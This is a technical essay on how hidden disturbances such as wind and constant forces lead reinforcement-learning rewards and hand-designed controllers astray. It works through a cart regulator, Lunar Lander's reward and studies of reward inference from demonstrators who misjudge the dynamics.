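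| Controller | Command at rest | Resting point | Cost per step | Within 0.1 of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR for $w = 0$ | −0.19 | 1.62 | 2.76 | No |
| Memoryless policy trained with the force | −0.50 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Integral action | −1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |

The reward ranks the only acceptable controller last. The controller with integral action meets the designer's expectation using the agent's own sensor, so the expectation is feasible, but the optimal policy violates it. By the diagnostic order above, the reward is therefore at fault. The regulator is also at fault, because it doesn't reach the resting point with the highest reward. Correcting that would bring the cart from 1.62 to 1, which is still ten times as far from the mark as the designer allows.

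The 0.1 limit could be the mistake instead, for example if $\rho u^2$ measured the price of electricity and the designer would accept the offset to halve the total cost. In many control tasks, however, the penalty is meant only to prevent violent commands, and nobody has worked out how much accuracy a unit of effort is worth.

As with the lander's wind sensor, better information wouldn't help. With an exact model and no noise, an agent with memory can calculate the force after a single step, as $w = x_{t+1} - ax_t - u_t$, but the written reward is highest when the agent uses this to find the resting point with the lowest cost. Li and colleagues also designed a controller that reaches the optimal resting point of a linear system without knowing the disturbance. With this cost function, it would take the cart to 1.

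### When the controller is at fault instead

Suppose the spring is gone, so $a = 1$ and the cart stays wherever the last command left it unless the force moves it. The designer keeps the same cost and still believes that $w = 0$. Holding the cart at any position $x$ now takes a command of $-1$, and the cost is $x^2 + 4$. Resting away from the mark doesn't reduce the effort, so the resting point with the lowest cost is $x = 0$.

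For $a = 1$, the regulator still leaves the cart off target. The Riccati equation becomes $p^2 - p - 4 = 0$, so $p \approx 2.56$ and $K \approx 0.39$. The cart rests at $1/0.39 \approx 2.56$, further from the target than before, with a cost of about 10.56. A controller with integral action brings the cart to rest at 0, with a cost of 4. Here the reward ranks the acceptable controller well above the regulator, and the offset comes entirely from computing the regulator with the wrong model.

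A system with $a = 1$ adds up its own commands. Boyd notes in *Integral action* that control systems for such systems have integral action automatically. This is enough to follow a constant target exactly when no other force acts on the system. But the system adds up any outside force together with the commands, so the controller has to do its own integration to cancel a constant force.

The offsets do not show which reward is at fault. An engineer who saw only the two regulators might well blame the reward more in the second system, because the cart ends up further from the mark there. To tell which reward is at fault, the engineer has to find the resting point with the lowest cost, or at least compare the cost of the regulator with that of a controller that meets the expectation.

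The verdict for $a = 1$ also depends on ignoring the discount factor. The discounted and undiscounted versions of the regulator problem generally have different optimal policies, as *A homotopic approach to policy gradients for linear quadratic regulators* (2021) points out. With discounting, the optimal resting point is

$$x^*_\gamma = \frac{\rho(1/\gamma - a)w}{1+\rho(1-a)(1/\gamma - a)}.$$

For $a = 0.5$ this hardly matters, since the resting point moves only from 1 to 1.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For $a = 1$ it moves from 0 to an acceptable 0.04 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but to an unacceptable 0.44 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving closer to the mark takes an extra push now and reduces the error only later, so a low $\gamma$ discourages it. The reward is then misspecified after all, even though the designer's cost for each step hasn't changed.

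### Lowering the effort penalty

Back in the system with $a = 0.5$, the obvious repair is to lower $\rho$. The cheapest resting point is within 0.1 of the mark if

$$\frac{0.5\rho}{1+0.25\rho} \leq 0.1,$$

which means $\rho \leq 4/19 \approx 0.21$. The designer has to cut the penalty to about a nineteenth of its original value. The three controllers then cost about 2.63, 1.05 and 0.21 per step, so the one with integral action comes first.

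The right value of $\rho$ depends on a force that the designer doesn't know about. If the force were 2 instead of 1, the limit would be about 0.10. No positive $\rho$ makes the mark the optimal resting point, so the designer needs an upper bound on the force, and the problem returns if the force is larger than expected. A small penalty also gives less protection against violent commands, which was the reason for including it.

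Lowering $\rho$ doesn't fix the regulator either. If the designer recomputes it for $\rho = 0.21$, still assuming no force, the gain rises from 0.118 to about 0.416 and the cart rests at 1.09. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the gain approaches 0.5 and the resting point approaches 1. The regulator never pushes hard enough, however small the penalty, because in the model without the force a gain of 0.5 already brings the cart to the mark in one step. Someone who tried this fix only on the regulator could wrongly conclude that the penalty had nothing to do with the problem.

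### Penalising changes in the command

The designer can instead penalise how much the command changes:

$$c_t = x_t^2 + \rho(u_t - u_{t-1})^2.$$

A cart at rest has a constant command, so the second term is zero and the cost is $x^2$. The lowest-cost resting point is 0 for every constant force and every positive $\rho$, so the designer doesn't need to know that a force exists. Under this cost, the three controllers score 2.62, 1 and 0 per step at rest.

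The optimal policy for this cost has integral action, even though nobody asked for it. Subtracting the equation of motion for one step from that for the next removes $w$:

$$x_{t+1} - x_t = a(x_t - x_{t-1}) + (u_t - u_{t-1}).$$

This is an ordinary regulator problem with the change in the command as its input. For $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 4$, the solution is

$$u_t - u_{t-1} = -0.353x_t - 0.251(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

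Adding up these changes gives a command that depends on the present error and the sum of past errors. If the cart starts at the mark when the force begins to act, the cart moves out to 1, then returns and stays within 0.1 of the mark from step six onward. *Discrete LQ optimal control with integral action* (Di Ruscio, 2012) presents an optimal controller of this incremental form for systems with several inputs and outputs.

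The drawback is that the reward no longer penalizes a constant command, however large it is. This is fine if the penalty was only meant to keep the motion smooth. If effort drains a battery, the reward no longer reflects that, and the agent will hold the cart on the mark against any force its motor can resist. The reward also depends on the previous command, so the state must include that command for the task to remain a Markov decision process.

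Engineers often get a similar result by penalizing the accumulated error as well as $x$ and $u$. If the system then settled anywhere other than the mark, the accumulated error, and so the cost, would grow without limit. The penalty on the command remains, but it no longer shifts the resting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) uses the negative of such a cost as the reward for its learning algorithms, so they optimize the same objective as a regulator with integral action.

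### What the policy must be able to do

A better reward is of little use if the policy can't produce the behaviour it favours. A memoryless policy $u = -Kx$ is stable only if $a - K$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so $K$ must be below $1 + a$. Its resting point therefore satisfies

$$x = \frac{w}{1-a+K} > \frac{w}{2} = 0.5.$$

No stable policy of this form can bring the offset to 0.5 or below, whatever the reward. Under the cost with $\rho = 0.21$, the formula for the best gain gives 9.5, but the cart becomes unstable at 1.5. Training would push the gain towards that limit, and the closer it gets, the longer the cart swings from side to side before settling. The cost that penalises changes in the command would push the gain the same way. Åström and Murray show the same conflict between accuracy and stability in a system with three delays in a row. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and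 17 per cent of the target, and the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

Adding a constant to the policy removes the limit. With $u = -1 - 0.118x$, the cart settles exactly on the mark. Early control engineers set such a constant by hand and called it the reset value, and a neural network with a bias term can learn it from experience. But each constant is correct for only one force. If the force reverses to $w = -1$, the cart comes to rest at about $-3.24$, twice as far from the mark as under the original regulator. A policy with integral action finds the new constant by itself, but it needs memory to do so.

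## What hidden disturbances do to learned and hand-designed policies

In the cart example, the regulator missed the mark because of its model, while the trained policy missed it because of its reward. To test whether larger systems behave this way, one could hide a disturbance from an engineer, ask the engineer to write both a reward and a controller, and compare the controller with a policy trained on the reward under the true dynamics. The studies in this section provide only indirect evidence, because the researchers knew about the disturbances and most of them compared learning algorithms with one another. Lunar Lander comes first because its public code makes it possible to work out how wind affects each part of the reward.

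### Lunar Lander's reward in wind

In Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of the task, every state of the craft has a score:

$$\phi = -100\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - 100\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2} - 100|\theta| + 10(l_1+l_2).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the position relative to the centre of the pad, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the speeds, $\theta$ is the tilt in radians, and each $l$ is 1 if that leg is on the ground. The code rescales positions and speeds, so the edge of the screen is at $x = 1$ and the edge of the pad at $x = 0.2$. The reward for a frame is the change in the score minus the cost of fuel:

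$$r_t = \phi_{t+1} - \phi_t - 0.3m_t - 0.03n_t,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 when the main engine fires and $n_t$ is 1 when a side engine fires. On the last frame, +100 or −100 replaces this amount instead of being added to it, as Smolyanskiy and Shock note in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models* (2026).

Because the reward depends on changes in the score, most of it cancels over a flight. A craft that leans by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, loses 20 points as it tilts and regains them as it straightens up. Without discounting, leaning into the wind all the way down does not in itself lower the total reward, as long as the craft lands upright. Chowdhury and Joshi point out that the distance term in their rocket's reward cancels in the same way.

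With discounting, the craft gets the points back later, when they are worth less. This has the same effect as a penalty of $(1-\gamma) \times 100|\theta|$ per frame. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for a lean of 0.2 radians is 0.2 points per frame, two-thirds of the penalty for firing the main engine. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it is a tenth of that. How much the reward discourages leaning therefore depends heavily on $\gamma$, which many designers would regard as a training setting.

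The fuel penalty doesn't cancel. The sizes, densities and engine powers in the code imply that the main engine has to fire on about 57 per cent of frames to hold the craft at a constant height. At 50 frames per second, the craft loses about 8.6 points per second this way. On level ground, a craft that comes to rest at $x = 0.3$, outside the pad, scores only 20 points less on distance than one at $x = 0.1$, on the pad. Hovering for 2.3 seconds loses the same number of points. If wind makes getting back over the pad take longer than that, landing outside earns more reward. Discounting strengthens this incentive, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a delay of one second reduces the present value of the 100 points for landing by 39 per cent.

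The wind is a sideways force on the craft's centre. The turbulence setting adds a torque, which turns the craft. Despite the setting's name, the torque varies slowly, following the same formula as the wind but with its own random offset. Both stop once a leg touches the ground.

At the default wind power of 15, the peak force is about 29 per cent of the craft's weight, and the craft must lean about 16 degrees to hold its place. Leaning this far takes only 4 per cent more thrust than hovering upright, so the main disadvantage of wind is likely to be the extra time in the air.

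Wind also affects the speed term. At its default peak, it can change the reward by up to 1.2 points in a single frame whatever the agent does, which is four times the penalty for firing the main engine. These changes cancel out by the time the craft is at rest, but they make it harder to learn which actions helped. Even in the default task, Smolyanskiy and Shock found that the current observation and action explained only 29 per cent of the variance in the reward per frame. This rose to 97 per cent when they added the next observation and left out the last frame of each flight.

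### The built-in heuristic

The heuristic that comes with the task leans towards the pad. Its target tilt in radians is

$$\theta_{\text{target}} = 0.5x + v_x,$$

with a limit of 0.4 in either direction. In still air this works because the target returns to zero as the craft comes to rest over the pad. In a steady wind the craft has to keep leaning, and with $v_x = 0$ the heuristic only asks for a lean if $x$ isn't zero. The craft can therefore hold its place only where the offset produces the right tilt.

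At the peak of the default wind, this happens at $x \approx 0.57$, more than halfway to the edge of the screen. At a wind power of 5, it happens at about 0.19, just inside the edge of the pad. The heuristic also sets a target height of $0.55|x|$, which tends to keep the craft up until it is over the pad. In a strong, steady wind, the craft could hover off to one side.

These figures are estimated from the code, not measured. The wind in Lunar Lander swings back and forth every few seconds, so in an actual run the lander would probably drift back and forth too. But the fault is the same as in the cart's regulator, which also needs a position error to produce a lasting push.

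### Teaching rules of thumb instead of a reward

*Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, by Shan Yang, combines an engineer's knowledge with learning in a method called prescriptive policy learning, or PPL. The engineer picks quantities $q$ that the engines affect directly, such as the speed of descent, and writes a reference $\tilde q(s)$ for the value they should have in each state. Training then scores each action by how much closer it brings $q$ to the reference:

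$$\delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\|\tilde q(s)-q(s)\|^2 - \tfrac12\|\tilde q(s)-q(s')\|^2\right].$$

The algorithm makes actions with a high $\delta$ more likely. It considers only the next state $s'$, not the rest of the flight.

For Lunar Lander, Yang wrote references for the vertical, horizontal and rotational speeds. Under these references, the craft should slow to 0.8 metres per second at touchdown, lean only as far as it needs to move sideways, and land upright. Writing them required knowing the strength of the engines and of gravity, but not a model of the wind. The engineer decides how the craft should move, and training finds the commands that produce that motion, with or without wind.

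Yang compared PPL with several algorithms trained on the default reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts a policy in small steps, the deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return of each action, and soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. PPO-R is PPO with $\delta$ as its reward. The wind power was 5, a third of the default, and the turbulence was the default 1.5. The table shows the percentage of flights that ended with the craft at rest, as a mean and standard deviation over ten training runs.

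| Method | Trained on | Still air | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | Speed references | 100.0 ± 0.2 | 84.6 ± 3.0 |
| PPO | Default reward | 98.8 ± 1.5 | 81.2 ± 26.3 |
| DQN | Default reward | 57.2 ± 30.5 | 25.2 ± 28.0 |
| SAC | Default reward | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| PPO-R | $\delta$ as a reward | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

PPL also learned much faster. In wind, it reached 90 per cent success in about 29,000 steps, while PPO took about 790,000. Yang also tested PPL policies in wind after training them only in still air. They landed in 72.5 per cent of flights, at a median touchdown speed of 0.63 metres per second, almost the same as in still air. There is no matching test for PPO, so we can't tell whether its policies would have transferred worse.

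In about half of PPL's failures in wind, and in most failures of the policies trained without wind, the craft was still airborne at the time limit. These craft weren't following the reference descent speed, which is always at least 0.8 metres per second and would have landed them in about 12 of the 20 seconds available. One possible reason is that a leaning craft moves sideways by firing its main engine, which also lifts it, so the references for sideways and downward speed can require opposite commands.

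PPO-R failed even though it used the same engineering knowledge as PPL, probably because $\delta$ gives credit for reducing a deviation but subtracts nothing when a change in state moves the reference. Although $\delta$ works well one step at a time, an agent that adds it up over a whole flight may gain by repeatedly going off course and correcting. In another of Yang's tasks, flying through gaps in barriers, PPO-R fired its thrusters in 115 of 116 steps and passed close to the edges, whereas PPL fired in 86 and stayed near the middle.

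### Why a low success rate isn't enough

The drop from 98.8 to 81.2 per cent does not show that the default reward is misspecified in wind. PPO, DQN and SAC all used the same reward, yet their success in still air ranged from 98.8 per cent to zero, so the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the wind. PPL, which never uses the default reward, also did worse in wind, so the task itself may be harder there.

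The averages also don't show that PPL beats PPO in wind, because they differ by only 3.4 percentage points and the standard error of PPO's average is about 8 points. Two of the ten PPO runs never reached 90 per cent success during training. If those two account for all the variation between PPO runs, the other eight averaged about 94 per cent, well above PPL. The more reliable finding is that PPO's results vary much more between runs than PPL's.

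A high success rate wouldn't show that the reward was well specified, because Yang counts a flight as a success if the craft comes to rest, even off the pad. A policy that landed off the pad on every windy flight would score 100 per cent. The published results give touchdown speeds but not landing positions, so they can't show whether the reward led any policies to land off the pad.

A better test would be to compare returns as described earlier, using the PPL and PPO policies, and record where each flight ended. MO-Gymnasium's version of the task, *MO-Lunar-Lander*, reports the landing result, the score changes and the two fuel penalties separately, so it could show whether saved fuel accounted for any difference.

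The way a trained policy picks its actions can also ruin its results. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained a network to imitate successful human pilots. It averaged 185.6 points over 20 flights when it picked actions at random according to its learned probabilities, but −190.2 when it always took the most probable action. The pilots had fired the main engine on 42 per cent of frames, and the network had learned how often to fire. Always taking the most probable action turned a 55 per cent chance of firing into firing on every frame.

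In *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026) trained three algorithms on recorded Lunar Lander flights instead of letting them practise. They scored each algorithm on a scale where 0 is the average return of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert policy. Conservative Q-learning, which avoids overrating actions that are rare in the records, fell from 101.2 in still air to 96.9 in wind. A decision transformer, which predicts the next action from past ones and a requested return, fell from 90.4 to 83.5. A version of the decision transformer with a separate estimate of each action's return barely changed, from 91.7 to 91.6.

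Helson and colleagues explain that if a gust helped a recorded flight to a high return, a decision transformer may copy actions that fail in other winds. But the drops in performance are small compared with the spread between flights. The wind also seems to have been weak. If the published formula is exact, the sideways force peaked at a tenth of the library's default, although the torque was at full strength. The expert was itself trained on the default reward, so if that reward favours landing in the field, an expert that lands there still defines a score of 100.

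### An arm that has to hold itself up

Yang's experiments with Reacher come closer to the ideal comparison because they include a hand-designed controller. Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints that must bring its fingertip to a target. Yang first added gravity, then a random payload, errors in motor strength and random noise in the torques, which are the turning forces at the joints. The controller applied a torque proportional to the difference between each joint's speed and a reference speed, which was always based on the standard arm. SAC and PPO trained on the default reward, which penalises distance from the target and squared torque. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended within 2 centimetres of the target.

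| Method | Standard arm | Gravity | Gravity and other disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed controller | 100.0 | 69.0 | 59.0 |
| PPL | 99.2 | 99.3 | 95.2 |
| SAC on the default reward | 98.7 | 37.9 | 9.8 |
| PPO on the default reward | 68.2 | 14.7 | 3.1 |

Like the cart's regulator, the controller can balance a constant load only while the arm is away from the target. With a low gain the arm stops short, and with a high gain the motors reach their limits. Yang tried seven gains and reported the best result for each setting, which makes the controller look better. But integral action, which the controller lacked, might have removed much of the error.

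The learned policies fail differently. Holding the arm up requires a constant torque, which the default reward penalises at every step. PPL, which is not subject to this penalty, used 17.7 units of control energy (the sum of squared torques) in the hardest setting, up from 4.5 on the standard arm. SAC and PPO stayed below 2. Their low energy use is what one would expect if letting the arm sag earns more reward than holding it at the target, much as resting the cart away from the mark did.

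I think the reward is a likely cause, particularly since SAC did so well on the standard arm. But SAC could also have failed to learn a harder task within its training budget. Yang doesn't report what the PPL policies would have earned under the default reward, which would help settle the question.

### Two studies of rocket landing

Two 2026 studies of simulated landing differ in what the policy observes. Chowdhury and Joshi hide the wind from the policy. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) includes the disturbing force, the thrust misalignment and the engine's loss of efficiency in the policy's observations. In both studies, the designers knew about the disturbances when they wrote the reward.

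Chowdhury and Joshi tested one trained landing policy that couldn't observe the wind. It landed successfully in 96.7 per cent of 100,000 episodes. Success was 98.8 per cent in calm air and stayed near 99 per cent in moderate weather, up to a severity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 88.1 per cent above 0.8, and to 68.1 per cent in the strongest mean winds. These results don't show how much observing the wind would have helped, because the study has no comparison policy and the severity setting also increases sensor noise, command delays and engine errors.

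In four out of five failures, the rocket touched down slowly enough but missed the pad. Weak control is a more likely explanation than the reward, although a reward that favoured landing off the pad would be expected to cause the same kind of failure. This reward adds 40 to 55 points for a gentle landing on the pad with little tilt and subtracts 15 to 23 for a similar landing off it. The penalties for time and thrust are at most 0.017 points per decision.

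The reward has a different gap, which concerns tilt. For the final stage of training, Chowdhury and Joshi removed the running penalties on tilt so that the rocket could lean to steer and brake, which is sensible for a craft that has to fly in wind. But their definition of success has no limit on tilt either, and one landing counted as a success was at 50.7 degrees. The final bonus is reduced for tilt, but such a landing still earns 20 to 30 points. Chowdhury and Joshi acknowledge that their success rate is not the rate of stable, upright landings. Most successful landings were much closer to vertical, with an average tilt of 4.9 degrees.

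Leiva-Vélez and colleagues first trained a lander without disturbances, then with random ones, and finally against a second agent that chose the disturbances. This adversary could change them only gradually and had to stay within the limits used for the random ones. It still found sequences that made the randomly trained lander much less accurate, even though the lander could observe every disturbance. Further training against the adversary made the lander more robust to strong disturbances but less precise under some mild ones. The researchers present the results mostly as plots and call them preliminary.

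The two rewards in the paper don't add up to zero, although the paper presents the contest as a zero-sum game. The lander earns points for progress along a planned route and loses points for using thrust, while the adversary's reward is the lander's final distance from the pad. The adversary can therefore succeed either by overpowering the lander or by finding conditions in which the lander collects a good return and still ends up far from the pad. Landing accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a weak policy from a misspecified reward.

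### Which policy fails more safely

The cart's two ways of missing the mark have counterparts in these larger tasks, and they call for different precautions.

| | Hand-designed for still air | Trained with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the miss | The controller has no way to cancel the force | The reward makes cancelling the force too expensive |
| Stronger disturbance | The offset usually grows steadily | The policy may switch to another behaviour, such as landing in the field |
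| Usual remedy | Higher gain or integral action | A different reward |
| More training | Not applicable | The policy may miss more consistently |

The hand-designed policy is safer when an engineer can put a limit on the disturbance and leave room for the offset. For Lunar Lander's heuristic, an engineer can predict with a short calculation before the first flight that the offset will be almost half the pad's width at a wind power of 5, and far too large at 15. No similar calculation is available for a neural network, and a small increase in wind could change whether it hovers for longer or lands outside the pad. But being able to predict the offset helps little if there is an obstacle beside the pad, or if the controller becomes unstable before it settles.

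A learned policy is safer when its reward depends on outcomes that the person wants in all conditions. In Yang's barrier task, the default reward gives 10 points for each barrier passed and 100 for passing all eight, and subtracts 10 for a collision. It has no penalty for effort, so the agent can't increase its reward by pushing less against the wind. PPO passed every barrier in 99.8 per cent of episodes in the stronger wind. But that wind was random at each step, so the task didn't test a persistent wind.

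A learned policy has this advantage only if its training included the disturbance. A policy trained in a windless simulator depends on the designer's assumption of no wind, just as a hand-written controller does, but nobody can read that assumption off the network's weights. In real flight, the policy may drift like the hand-written controller or behave less predictably in states that were absent from its training.

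Hovering to one side until time runs out is an obvious failure, but a soft landing beside the pad is easier to miss. A craft that lands this way on every windy flight can have a high return, low fuel use and, if the test only checks whether it came to rest, a perfect success rate.

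## Rewards inferred from people who misjudge the dynamics

A designer who can't find a good reward may try to infer one from demonstrations instead. The designer then doesn't have to choose weights for tilt and fuel, but the demonstrator's mistaken beliefs about the task can still distort the reward. Suppose a pilot trying to land on the pad doesn't know about a crosswind. The pilot steers as if the air were still, and the craft drifts and lands in the field. An algorithm that assumes the pilot knew about the wind will infer that the pilot wanted to land in the field.

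A disturbance such as wind may also appear only when a robot uses the inferred reward. If the pilot flew in calm air with a correct idea of how the craft moves, the demonstrations are sound evidence of what the pilot wants, but they may not cover what matters in wind.

### The likelihood of an action

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning model the demonstrator as noisily rational, which means that better actions are more probable. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, kept this model but replaced the true dynamics with the person's internal dynamics, which are the dynamics the person believes the system has. With $\hat T$ for the internal dynamics, the probability of an action is

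$$P(a \mid s; R, \hat T) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')},$$

where

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

$Q$ is the return the person expects after an action, with a bonus for keeping later choices varied. The craft itself follows the true dynamics $T$, so the probability of a whole flight from a given start is

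$$\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t; R, \hat T)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The second factor doesn't depend on the reward, so it doesn't affect which reward fits best. The internal dynamics matter because they determine $Q$. The usual method computes $Q$ with $T$ instead of $\hat T$, which is correct only if the person knows how the craft moves.

Even with a single decision, the inferred reward can be the reverse of the true one. Suppose the pilot can either come straight down or lean left, and values the pad at two points more than open ground. In still air, coming straight down leads to the pad and leaning leads to open ground. The actual wind reverses these outcomes. A pilot who believes the air is still comes straight down with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$, and so lands on open ground 88 per cent of the time. An algorithm that assumes the pilot knows about the wind infers that open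 ground is worth two points more than the pad. More demonstrations strengthen this mistaken inference.

### How the error can hide

The error isn't always this obvious. Take the cart from the worked example, with the spring ($a = 0.5$), a hidden force of 1 and an effort penalty of 4. A person who wants the cart at 0 and doesn't know about the force would use the regulator, $u = -0.118x$, and the cart would come to rest at 1.62. Suppose an algorithm knows that the person's cost has the form $(x-m)^2 + 4u^2$ and only has to infer the target $m$. The answer depends on what it assumes and which data it fits:

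| Force the person is assumed to believe in | Data the algorithm fits | Inferred target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | Commands | 0 |
| 1 (the true force) | Commands or resting point | 1.24 |
| 0, in a simulator without the force | Resting point | 3.24 |

The rule $u = -0.118x$ is exactly optimal both for someone who ignores the force and wants the cart at 0 and for someone who knows about the force and wants the cart at 1.24. More demonstrations under this force cannot distinguish the two. A policy trained on the wrong target would also stop at 1.62, as the person's cart did, so comparing it with the demonstrations would not reveal the error. In still air, it would stop at 0.62.

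An algorithm that leaves the force out of its model can infer the right reward, because the person doesn't know about the force either. Adding the force makes the inferred reward worse, unless the model also includes the person's ignorance of it. Leaving the force out only works if the algorithm fits the person's commands. If it instead matches positions in a simulator without the force, it treats the person as having deliberately pushed the cart out to 1.62 against the spring, and the inferred target is further off than before.

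Demonstrations under different forces can help. If the force reverses, the person still uses the same rule, and an algorithm that assumes they know about the force now infers a target of −1.24. People's goals rarely depend on the force, so an inferred target that changes with it suggests that the person isn't allowing for it.

### Learning what the person believes

Reddy and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by first watching the person do tasks with known rewards, where mistakes are evidence about the person's internal model of the dynamics. The algorithm can then use its estimate of that model to interpret behaviour in a task with an unknown reward.

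For each training task $i$, with known reward $R_i$ and demonstrations $D_i$, the method fits a function $Q_i$. All the tasks share one model $\hat T$. The fit minimises

$$\sum_i \left[-\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log P_i(a\mid s) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2\right],$$

with

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

The first term favours $Q_i$ that explain the person's actions well. The second penalises any $Q_i$ that doesn't follow from the known reward and the shared dynamics, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. With continuous states, the method samples states instead of summing over all of them.

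One training task usually isn't enough to infer what a person believes about the dynamics. If the person always heads for the same target, the algorithm can fit any behaviour by assigning them the belief that every action leads there. Training on several targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the internal dynamics to outcomes that some action could really produce. This helped when the simulated person's errors were the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when the errors varied from place to place.

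Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated people in a seven-by-seven grid. Each person had the four movement commands mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down, but otherwise acted almost optimally. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover useful rewards when it used the true dynamics, but recovered accurate ones when it used the estimated internal dynamics. Estimating the reward and the dynamics together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect this to a theoretical analysis by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed how hard it is to infer a person's preferences and their errors from the same behaviour.

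In another study, 12 people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. There was no wind, but the players still misjudged the physics. They crashed often, and the internal dynamics that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real one. The researchers used this estimate to build an assistant that worked out where the player expected each command to take the craft, then chose a command that would actually take it there. With its help, players crashed significantly less often and succeeded significantly more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

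The study is good evidence that an estimate of internal dynamics can be useful for real people, but it didn't test reward inference. The slower game speed may partly reflect slow reactions. Without help, players made only 18 actions per minute, and someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts late might look like someone who expects the craft to move more slowly.

For a hidden wind, the method would need one or two extra numbers in $\hat T$, well within the maximum of seven that Reddy and colleagues used in their continuous tasks. It also requires the person's beliefs to stay the same, which is harder to satisfy. That assumption is reasonable for a pilot who never notices the wind, even if the wind changes between flights. But a pilot who notices the drift will start to correct for it, and a single estimate of their beliefs would then mix flights from before and after they noticed.

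### How accurate the model of the person must be

No estimate of a person's beliefs will be perfect, and a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and under every reward. The demonstrated actions are this person's most likely actions, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

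The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the demonstrations. In one example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1. For certain rewards, the person is a billion times as likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is narrow enough, this barely changes their overall behaviour, but it completely changes which reward best explains the observed action. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to behave this way.

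They also prove a positive result for smoother behaviour. Let $\theta^*$ be the reward parameters that the correct model of the person would give, $\tilde\theta$ those that the assumed model gives, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. If the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with constant $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

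Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the average on the right is over states the person visits. Because the bound is on the squared distance, a model with one hundredth of the average divergence reduces the bound on the distance itself only to one tenth.

For false internal dynamics, they bound the right-hand average by

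$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\Delta_P$ is the largest difference between the person's transition probabilities and the assumed ones. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $80{,}000\,\Delta_P$. The bound does fall to zero as the model improves, but $\Delta_P$ would have to be tiny before it said much about any particular inference.

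Their experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In three grid worlds, a simulated person wanted to reach a goal past lava and could settle for a smaller reward on the way. Commands went wrong 30 per cent of the time, but the person believed this happened less often and so took more risks. An algorithm that assumes they know the risk would tend to overestimate how much they value the goal. The error in the inferred value grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. Results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the simulated pilot misjudged the engines and the unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad.

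Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these flights, then mixed it with a near-optimal policy in varying proportions to produce a range of models of the person. The inferred pad position became more accurate as the model approached the imitation policy. The imitation policy was a correct model by construction, so the experiment shows that partial improvements to the model help, but not how to get an accurate model for a new task.

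In the cart example too, a small force causes only a small error. If an algorithm wrongly assumes that the person knows about the force $w$, the inferred target is off by $1.24w$. But the algorithm only had to infer one number and was given the form of the cost. Results are much worse if the reward can be any function.

### Demonstrations from one environment, control in another

The person may understand the dynamics perfectly well where they give the demonstrations, while the robot has to work somewhere else. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied an expert who acts optimally under dynamics $T^E$ and a learner that has to act under $T^L$. The learner looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. Viano and colleagues compare its return $V_2$, under the expert's true reward, with the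 return $V_1$ it would have had if the expert had demonstrated the task under $T^L$:

$$|V_1 - V_2| \leq \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a}\big\|T^L(\cdot\mid s,a)-T^E(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1.$$

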